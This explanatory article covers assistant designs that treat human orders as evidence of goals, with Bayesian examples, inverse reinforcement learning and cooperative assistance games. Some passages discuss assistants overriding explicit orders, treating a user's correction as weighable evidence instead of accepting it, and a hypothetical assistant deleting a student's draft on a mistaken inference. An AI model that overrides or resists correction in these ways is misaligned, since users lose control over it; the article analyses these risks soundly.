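# Treating human behavior as evidence rather than instruction in assistant design

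## Orders and evidence: two ways to read what a person does

Treating human behavior as evidence is an approach to designing AI assistants, from household robots to chatbots that run errands online. The assistant takes a person's request, together with whatever else the person says and does, as a clue to what the person wants, and it acts on its best estimate of that. The approach draws on probability theory and the economics of choice. It competes with an older and simpler design, in which the person's request defines the task and the machine carries it out.

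An *order-following assistant* does only what the person explicitly told it to do. A *goal-inferring assistant* treats orders and other behavior as evidence about a goal and acts on its estimate of that goal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines both precisely. In its model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot chooses what to do after each order. The "blindly obedient" robot always takes the action just ordered. The goal-inferring robot uses the whole history of orders to estimate what the person values, and takes the action that does best by that estimate. This is often the action the person just ordered, in which case the two robots behave identically.

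Nobody can build an assistant that purely follows orders, because words leave too much open. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines Harriet stopping at a gas station in the desert and telling her robot, Robbie, to fetch her a cup of coffee. The station has none, so Robbie travels at three miles an hour to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later with the dried remains of a cup of coffee. Russell offers this as an example of literal-mindedness, but even Robbie had to interpret the order. He took "coffee" to mean a drink rather than a sack of beans, and he assumed that any distance would do because Harriet hadn't set a limit. Assistants that follow orders and assistants that treat them as evidence are therefore better thought of as two ends of a range. Assistants along this range differ in how much besides the plain words can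 affect their interpretation, and in whether any of it can outweigh those words. "Do What I Mean" software, which dates from around 1970, was already some way from the order-following end.

### One order for regular coffee

An example shows what it takes to outweigh a person's words. A customer at a coffee counter wants decaf on 95% of days and regular on the other 5%. The customer also misspeaks 5% of the time, saying one word but meaning the other. Today the customer says "regular".

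The assistant's *prior* is its set of probabilities before it hears anything: 95% for decaf, 5% for regular. The *likelihood* is the probability of hearing "regular" under each possibility. It is 95% if the customer wants regular and 5% if the customer wants decaf. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probabilities after the assistant has heard the order. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

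P(wants regular, given "regular") = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

Counting days makes this surprising answer easier to accept. Over 2,000 days, the customer wants decaf on 1,900 and says "regular" by mistake on 95 of those. The customer wants regular on the other 100 days and says so on 95. The assistant therefore hears "regular" on 190 days, and on half of them the customer wanted decaf.

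The order-following assistant pours regular. The goal-inferring assistant is undecided, because the order raised the probability that the customer wants regular from 5% to only 50%. If a sleepless night is worse for this customer than a dull morning, decaf is the better choice. The assistant could also ask.

Inference helps little here. If the two mistakes are equally bad, both assistants pour the wrong drink on 5% of days. The order-following assistant does so when the customer misspeaks, and the goal-inferring assistant has the same error rate however it breaks the tie. If the customer never misspeaks, an order of "regular" makes the posterior probability that they want regular 100%, and the two assistants behave identically. Inference helps only when people's orders are unreliable enough, and the assistant's other information good enough, for that information to correct the orders.

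### A general model of imperfect choice

The coffee example has only two possible goals and one kind of mistake. To handle more complex cases, researchers describe what a person wants with a list of numbers called the *reward parameters*, written θ (theta). The person knows θ, but the assistant does not and has to learn it. In the model of Milli and colleagues, each available action has measurable features, θ gives each feature a weight, and the value of the action is the weighted sum. For a drink, the features might be caffeine, heat, price and waiting time. A customer who avoids caffeine has a negative weight on caffeine, and a customer in a hurry has a large negative weight on waiting time.

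The assistant also needs a likelihood, which is to say an assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. Assuming perfect choice leads to absurd results. Russell gives the example of a lost chess game in *If We Succeed* (2022). The loser at some point made a move that led to a forced loss, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The usual remedy is to assume that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In symbols,

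P(choice, given θ) is proportional to exp(β × value of the choice under θ)

where exp is the exponential function and β (beta), the rationality parameter, fixes how closely choices follow value. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this rule in the field to papers by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. (Milli and colleagues divide by β where the formula above multiplies, so the scale in their paper runs backwards, and their β of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here.)

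Suppose the right drink is worth one unit more to the customer than the wrong one. At β = 0, the customer names a drink at random. At β = 1, the customer names the right one 73% of the time, and at β = 5, more than 99% of the time. A customer who names the wrong drink on one order in twenty has a β of about 2.9. As β grows without limit, the probability of naming the right drink approaches 100%.

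β therefore also measures how much an assistant can learn from a single act. When β is high, one choice nearly settles what the person wants. When β is zero the choice carries no information at all, and an assistant that hears "regular" should stay at its prior of 5%.

The formula implies that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the difference in value between the two drinks doubles and β stays at 2.9, the slip rate falls from one in twenty to about one in 360. That seems right for decisions people think over, but less obviously right for slips of the tongue, since a tired customer may misname a drink just as easily when the consequences are serious. Russell argues that machines will have to take account of the actual cognitive mechanisms behind human choices, and β, a single number, represents those only crudely.

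### Russell's three principles

*Human Compatible* gives the fullest statement of the goal-inferring design as a general program for AI, which Russell reduces to three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell intends these principles as guidance for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to consult.

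"Preferences" has a very wide meaning here. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might go on to lead, anything that could affect which life you would rather have counts as a preference, however far in the future it lies. A machine that learns a preference does not adopt it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that can learn people want coffee by watching them in the morning, though nobody needs the robot to want coffee itself.

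The principle about behavior matters most, and it serves two purposes for Russell. First, it ties the word "preference" to something observable. If a supposed preference made no difference to any choice a person made or might make, it would probably mean nothing to say that the person had it. Second, it gives a machine a way to learn what people want, without which the machine would be useless to them. Behavior includes failing to act. When Harriet accepts the window seat an airline assigns her without opening the seat map, Robbie can infer that she probably doesn't care much about aisle seats, provided that she noticed the assignment and wasn't in a hurry. Russell's later essay lists commands and requests alongside choices, inaction, permissions, artifacts and social structures. An order thus loses its special standing and becomes one kind of evidence among others, though it may be very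 strong evidence.

Russell contrasts all this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He treats the standard model as an extreme special case, suitable only where people can state the relevant objectives completely and correctly. Russell accepts that a machine could average over the goals a person might have and pursue the average if nothing could ever reduce its uncertainty, but this fails when further evidence can arrive. At the coffee counter, a machine that fixed its objective at dawn would pour decaf every day, whatever the customer said. Unlike the standard model, the alternative lets information flow from person to machine while the machine is running. *Assistance games*, in which person and machine share one goal that only the person knows, are the formal version of this alternative.

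### Why not just obey, and why not just infer

The argument against simply obeying people is that they state their objectives badly. The traditional example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cite an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

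The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the warning its best-known form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He noted that magic in stories tends to grant wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery killed his son. Wiener expected automated machines to follow instructions just as literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who use such machines had better be sure that the purpose they put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

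Wiener's sentence is about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete, a condition that writers who quote him often pass over quickly. When people can step in, a badly stated purpose is a nuisance they can fix.

Experience with self-driving cars suggests that stating purposes more carefully is only a partial answer to Wiener. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that people asked what they want from such a car will answer "collision avoidance". But a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Designers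 can add a rule about bags, but then another problem will come up. These examples don't show how often misstated goals do serious harm, but they make it hard to believe that anyone will write all the rules needed.

Inference also has drawbacks, as the coffee counter shows. Suppose the customer misspeaks on 10% of days instead of 5%. After hearing "regular", the assistant now puts the chance that the customer wants it at only 32%. If both mistakes are equally bad, it pours decaf whichever drink the customer asks for. The customer then gets the wrong drink on 5% of days, compared with 10% under plain obedience, but has to ask twice to get a regular coffee. Asking twice raises the probability to 81% if slips are independent.

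An assistant that infers goals is harder to predict than one that follows orders. The order alone is enough to predict what the order-following assistant will do, but to predict the goal-inferring one, the customer would also need to know its prior and the slip rate it assumes, neither of which the customer can see. The goal-inferring assistant is also harder to correct. Suppose the customer's doctor has lifted a ban on caffeine and the 95% figure is out of date. If the customer protests, the assistant treats the protest as one more piece of evidence and weighs it against a long record of decaf. Quanta Magazine reports that Russell sees two main challenges for his program: human behavior is so far from rational that the preferences behind it may be hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change. Either one can leave an assistant confidently wrong about what a person wants. *Corrigibility*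 means accepting correction, modification and shutdown without resistance, and a design that treats every correction as evidence does not guarantee it.

In an uncomfortable comparison between machines and slaves, Wiener wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He added that as machines learn for themselves, their designers and operators no longer effectively understand the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. That worry applies with some force to an assistant that draws conclusions about its own user.

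Milli and colleagues argue that a robot should obey some orders and not others. A self-driving car that is going too fast in the snow should give way when its owner tries to take over, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They also warn that disobedience by highly capable systems carries larger risks, from property damage to loss of life, and that any model a robot has of human preferences and behavior will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. They want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but until the models are better, they want designers to choose methods that "err on the side of obedience".

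## How behavior becomes evidence about goals

Most behavior, like a drive across town or an afternoon of cooking, is longer and less tidy than a choice between two drinks in a coffee order. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the standard way to infer what someone is trying to achieve from such behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine searches for behavior that scores well. IRL starts from the behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

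A simpler method is to copy the behavior. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the example of an expert driver who turns right at a particular intersection. An imitating machine learns to turn right there, while a machine using IRL tries to learn which features of the route the driver cared about. If roadworks close the street, the imitator hasn't learned what to do instead, but a machine that has learned that the driver wanted the quickest way to the station can look for another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a related reason for IRL from Ng and Russell (2000), that a reward function often describes behavior much more compactly than a rule for what to do in every situation.

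A common kind of IRL algorithm starts with an estimate of the reward parameters θ, predicts how a noisily rational person with those parameters would behave, and compares the prediction with what the real person did. If the real driver used highways more than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on highways and predicts again. It stops when the predicted and actual behavior match on average for each feature. The "value" of an action in the noisily rational formula now has to include everything likely to follow from it, since a driver may head away from the station to reach a faster road.

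### The options behind an act

People show what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating each of these behaviors as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw the options laid out. To use the behavior as evidence, a robot needs the set of options and a mapping from each option to the robot behavior it stands for. The mapping is necessary because the reward parameters θ can score a robot's motion but not a shove or the press of a button.

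| What the person does | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every course of action the person could have shown | That course of action |
| Compares two robot motions | The two motions on offer | That motion |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
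| Stops the robot | Stopping it, or doing nothing | Stopping: the motion so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the whole planned motion |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behavior it produces in the training environment |

A robot that takes a stop command literally halts and learns nothing else. But if it recognizes that the person could have let it continue, it can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do, and avoid the same plan tomorrow. Whether the robot then has an incentive to let people stop it is a separate question. In the last row, even a designer's specification counts as evidence. If the designer of a vacuum robot tested it only in homes without stairs, many reward functions would have worked equally well there, so the robot should stay uncertain about stairs.

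How much a robot can learn from an act also depends on which alternatives it considers. It could treat a push on its arm as a comparison between just two motions, the old one and the new one. If it considers every push the person could have given, it can also learn from how far the person moved the arm. The choice of method can be informative too, since someone who hits the stop button has decided against a gentle correction.

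Every act yields a likelihood, so a robot can combine evidence from different kinds of acts by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that the acts are independent once the goal is fixed. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### One update at two levels of rationality

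Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the assistant considers them equally likely. Under goal 1, option A is worth 3 and option B is worth 1. Under goal 2, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. The person chooses A. At β = 1, the noisily rational formula gives:

P(A, given goal 1) = e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

P(A, given goal 2) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

P(goal 1, given A) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

The even prior cancels out. At β = 0.2, the first two probabilities become 0.60 and 0.45, and the posterior for goal 1 is only 0.57. The same choice raises the assistant's confidence in goal 1 by 27 percentage points at β = 1 but by only 7 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, the person would have to choose A about four times in a row to make the assistant as confident as one choice does at β = 1.

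The β in these calculations is the assistant's assumption, and if it is too high, the assistant can infer the wrong goal. Suppose the person has goal 1 but a β of 0.2, and therefore chooses A 60% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 expects to see A 88% of the time under goal 1 and 27% under goal 2, so 60% fits neither. After 100 independent choices, this assistant will usually be more than 95% sure of one goal or the other, and it will favor the wrong one slightly more than half the time. With the correct β, it would favor the right goal about 93% of the time from the same number of choices.

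A mistake about the options can do similar damage. If B was out of stock, choosing A is no evidence and the assistant should stay at 50%, but it goes to 77% if it doesn't know about the shortage. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which applies whenever the assistant has to guess the options. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2021 study of such errors by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, but adds that research on wrong assumptions in IRL was still scarce, even though the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications.

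### Preferences in the state of a room

An assistant can learn what people want from the effects of behavior it never saw. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that by the time a household robot arrives, people have already arranged the house to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact and infer that Alice probably wants it that way. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

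Their algorithm is a form of IRL in which the demonstration is missing. For each candidate θ, it considers every history that could have left the room as the robot finds it, and adds up the probabilities:

P(room, given θ) = sum of P(history, given θ) over all histories that end in this room

It then looks for the θ that makes the room most probable and adds the resulting reward to the reward for the stated task.

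The researchers tested this in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, the robot walked around the vase. In another, it had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and started picking apples. In a third, a toy train was running and one of its two spare batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and gave it the last battery, even when the stated task didn't mention the train. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since that explained the missing one almost as well. Two other methods, which penalize changes to the room, also left the vase intact, but they picked no apples and let the train run down when the task didn't mention it.

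The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she had passed the vase. The result also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been at work, because if she picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she can't have wanted apples much.

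These tests gave the robot a complete model of how each room worked and a hand-written list of relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned components and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state. This makes the method more practical but doesn't solve the more basic problem that goals inferred from a room can conflict with a person's instructions. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a reward inferred from a messy room will not favor tidiness, even if Alice has just asked the robot to clean. Adding that reward to one based on her request requires someone to decide how much each should count. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask her.

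### Why behavior alone cannot settle the goal

All these methods assume that people choose at least roughly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a reward function and a *planner*, the decision procedure that turns the reward function into behavior, biases included. They proved that for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same behavior, which is all the assistant sees.

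A customer who orders decaf every day, for example, could be any of these:

- someone who likes decaf and chooses well
- someone who hates decaf and reliably chooses the worst option
- someone who wants nothing in particular and says "decaf" regardless
- someone whose only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what they do.

IRL also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choices, and an assistant can rule out many rival goals by watching a person who chooses well in enough different situations. But more observation doesn't help with the decaf list, because the proof already assumes the assistant knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

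Preferring the simplest explanation seems unlikely to pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behavior contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. The last two explanations on the list are almost that simple, because each consists of a description of the behavior plus a line or two of code. The true explanation seems to need a longer program, because it must also specify which acts were mistakes and how serious they were, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

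That last step is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann label its conclusion a conjecture. Their result about opposites doesn't depend on it. If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behavior, the reversed planner and reversed reward function fit it too, and the second pair is about as simple as the first in any reasonable programming language. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

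Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. A human observer could probably tell which goal she has from her behavior on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such an observer already brings many assumptions about how people think.

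Inferring goals from behavior requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior. Observation alone cannot supply them. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. People must share many more, because they constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Goal inference can therefore work, but designers have to build in some assumptions about people and take responsibility for them.

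### Writing the biases down, or learning them

Designers can supply assumptions by modeling particular biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which near-term rewards are disproportionately tempting. For example, many people would take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but $100 today over $110 tomorrow. In the model, a reward d time steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias.

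In one test by Evans and colleagues, a simulated diner goes to a donut store on two days out of three. On the other day, the diner takes a long detour around a donut store to reach a vegetarian cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the diner prefers the cafe and sometimes gives in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) also thought the diner preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the model, since the margin of error includes an even split, but it suggests that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they want most.

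Assuming the wrong bias when inferring a person's goals can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that explained everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy starting again.

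To avoid choosing a bias in advance, the same researchers trained a neural network to learn how a person plans. They tested it on twelve simulated demonstrators in gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, some prone to temptation, and half also made random errors. The score was the percentage of the best possible reward that a robot obtained by pursuing the inferred goal. On average, networks trained to assume perfect choice scored 67%, and networks trained to assume noisy rationality scored 80%. Learning the planner raised the score to 89% or 90% when the researchers revealed the demonstrator's goals on some tasks, and to 86% when the network started by assuming the demonstrator was close to optimal. Without either, it scored under 3%. The experiment illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the network could learn the demonstrators' biases from data only after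 someone had supplied an assumption or some known goals.

Shah and colleagues had reservations about their own method, because neural networks plan only approximately. An exact planner that assumed near-perfect choices scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator, against about 87% for the learned planners, and beat them on all five biased demonstrators that made no random errors. But it scored below 9% on two of the six that did. Exact planning is better only when its assumptions about noise are roughly right. All the demonstrators were simulated, and nobody knows in advance which kind a real person most resembles.

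### Mistakes that mislead and mistakes that inform

An assistant's conclusions about people's goals depend on how accurate its model of people is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the standard models are not robust to wrong assumptions about how heavily the person discounts the future or how the world works. These are theorems about what can go wrong, and they don't show how often it does.

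*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated a driver who tended not to notice icy patches and therefore drove over them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the driver saw the ice, so it has to attribute the behavior to a liking for ice or to random error. The researchers gave the IRL model the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, along with other adjustments. Even the best fit matched the driver poorly. It drove too erratically, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly avoided one of the two patches that the original driver crossed about equally often.

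Banerjee and colleagues instead infer what the driver pays attention to. Their method recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. But it takes the driver's goals as given, so it doesn't solve the harder problem of inferring goals and biases together, and they have yet to test it on human drivers.

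Mistakes can also make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person steers away from a hole regardless of which reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their goal. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, going up for one and down for the other. An assistant that knows the person is over-optimistic can infer their goal from the direction they take.

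A similar point holds for people still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option the person likes best but nothing reliable about the rest. For example, someone who always picks thrillers may hate every other genre or like them all equally.

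If the person is instead noisily rational, and their estimates of what they like improve over time, the observer can recover the full set of preferences, because the person's occasional choices of lesser options show how those options rank. The observer counts how often the person picks each option. The difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, divided by β. If β is 1, a viewer who picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10% values thrillers 0.7 units above comedies, and comedies 1.1 units above westerns. If β is 0.2, both gaps are five times as large. The ranking stays the same, but an assistant that must weigh a western against a ticket price or a long drive needs to know the size of the gaps, which it can't work out from the counts without knowing β.

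## Assistance games: a shared goal that only the person knows

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the assistant as an onlooker and assumes that the person does the task as if nobody were watching. People who want help rarely behave like that. Someone training a new colleague slows down, points things out and answers questions, and the colleague starts on the easy parts while still learning the rest. An assistance game can model both people's behavior.

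### The parts of the game and a round of play

The table lists the parts of the definition, with an example from the same paper in which a robot helps a person make office supplies.

| Part | Meaning | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and the round number |
| Aᴴ | What the person can do | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
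| Aᴿ | What the assistant can do | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | How likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters | θ is any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip made, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
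| γ | How much later rewards count compared with earlier ones | 1, so later rewards count in full |

A game begins with a random draw from P₀ that fixes the starting state and θ. Only the person learns θ, but the assistant knows P₀ and so knows how likely each θ was. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other chose. They then earn the same reward, and the state changes according to T. In the office-supplies game they take turns instead. The person makes something, the assistant watches and then makes something, and the game ends. The assistant's choices can depend on every state and action so far, but not on the rewards, which would often reveal θ.

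The person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though no rule of the game requires it, because a better-informed assistant earns more reward for both of them. Economists study a similar relationship as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) designs incentives for an employee (the agent) who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that with a machine the problem comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the right reward function could program it in.

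The shared reward also explains why an assistant can learn that people want coffee without wanting any itself. The assistant is rewarded when the person gets the coffee. Learning improves its estimate of what this person wants but never changes its objective.

Watching someone make coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way for a robot to learn the task. It would be better for the person to explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, or try making a cup under guidance, even if its first attempts are bad. Standard IRL doesn't account for this teaching, questioning, and practice because the robot assumes that the person is simply doing the task well.

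Alan Fern and colleagues described an earlier version of the idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In their hidden-goal model, an assistant helps someone whose goal it can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their game, in which θ names the goal. In Fern's model, the person is part of the environment, with habits that the assistant can predict. CIRL instead makes the person a player who can anticipate how the assistant will interpret an action and choose the action accordingly, which gives them a reason to teach the assistant that the person in Fern's model doesn't have.

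### Why someone who prefers staples should make a paperclip

The office-supplies game is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose θ = 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples earns 1.02 and making one of each earns 1.00. A person who thought only about this step would make two staples.

The robot moves next. Suppose it uses IRL to interpret the person's choice and assumes that they picked whatever earned the most immediately. Someone who does that makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. On seeing two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. It will get no more information, so its best option is to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of that range. Ninety staples then seem to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each only 50,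 so the robot makes 90 staples.

This is a bad result for a person who barely prefers staples. The two choices lead to these totals:

- Two staples from the person and 90 from the robot: 92 × 0.51 = 46.92
- One of each from the person and 50 of each from the robot: 51 × 0.49 + 51 × 0.51 = 51

The person gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.08 overall. The same reasoning applies whenever 51 is more than both 92 × θ and 92 × (1 − θ), which is true for any θ between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Within that range the person should make one of each item, and outside it two of the preferred item.

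A person who behaves this way breaks the robot's assumption, because they make one of each when an immediate reward-maximizer would not. This does no harm here, because the robot's best reply is the same even if it knows the person's new strategy. When the person makes one of each, the robot can now infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the average is still 0.5. Each player's strategy is therefore the best reply to the other's, which Hadfield-Menell calls a *pedagogic equilibrium* in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

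Teaching adds little on average in this game. If the robot learned nothing and always made 50 of each, the average total over all values of θ would be 51.5. Ordinary IRL, with no teaching, raises it to 69.0, and teaching raises it to about 69.3. Only the 11% of people whose θ falls in the middle range teach, and those near the edges of that range gain almost nothing from it.

### Teaching a robot to find its way

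Teaching matters much more when a single demonstration has to convey several preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot on a simulated grid, where reward was concentrated around certain points. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot then restarted from a random square and acted alone, using a standard IRL method to estimate the rewards.

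The researchers compared two ways of steering. The "expert" headed straight for the best spot on the map and stayed there, which showed the robot where that spot was but little else. The "instructive" demonstrator first calculated the proportions in which a robot that knew θ would be expected to visit the map's features. It then chose a path that balanced earning reward with showing the robot those features in those proportions. On a map with two attractive areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both.

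They ran both demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters and measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true parameters. In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, regret with three features on the map was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The robot used the same IRL method in every case, and that method didn't assume the demonstrator was teaching, so the whole improvement came from the choice of demonstration.

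In a follow-up that varied the rationality parameter β that the robot assumed, regret was lowest at an intermediate value, where the robot allows for some imperfection and is easier to teach. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing. At a very high β it expects only perfect paths, and since many values of θ share the same perfect path, the teacher cannot show the robot which one is right.

The demonstrators in this experiment were programs that knew exactly how the robot would learn, so the results show how much good teaching could help, but not how well real people would teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to gradually start giving instructive demonstrations too, and they warn designers to plan for this because wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs.

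The person and the robot can also settle into an equilibrium that is worse for both than another available to them. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proves this with a game in which the training map has no informative lava, the person may like lava or hate it, and more than one route is equally good. The two could agree that one route means "avoid lava" and another means "seek it". Without that agreement, the robot has no reason to read anything into the route and the person has no reason to choose it carefully, so neither gains by changing alone. In another part of the dissertation, a robot helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. Using actions purely as signals can be optimal there, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the person and the robot use different codes.

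### What the assistant needs to remember

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player must consider everything the other might have seen, and the number of possibilities grows rapidly with the length of the game. Assistance games are easier because the person's only private information is θ, which is fixed at the start, and both players observe everything else.

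Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.446, two paperclips if it is above 0.554, and one of each otherwise." The person applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action, works out which values of θ could have led to it, and issues the next pair of instructions.

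The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the full situation is the state of the world and θ. If the world has 100 possible states and there are 20 possible goals, the POMDP has 2,000 states. In a general cooperative game, each state would also have to include each player's private history.

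In any POMDP, the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the hidden part of the state contain everything useful about the past. The assistant can therefore play its part in an optimal pair of strategies by tracking only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ. An assistant at the coffee counter that puts the chance of "regular" at 81% doesn't need to remember which orders led it there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that both players know the prior and see the same actions, so either one can compute what the assistant now believes. A person who is teaching the assistant can use this to work out what still needs explaining.

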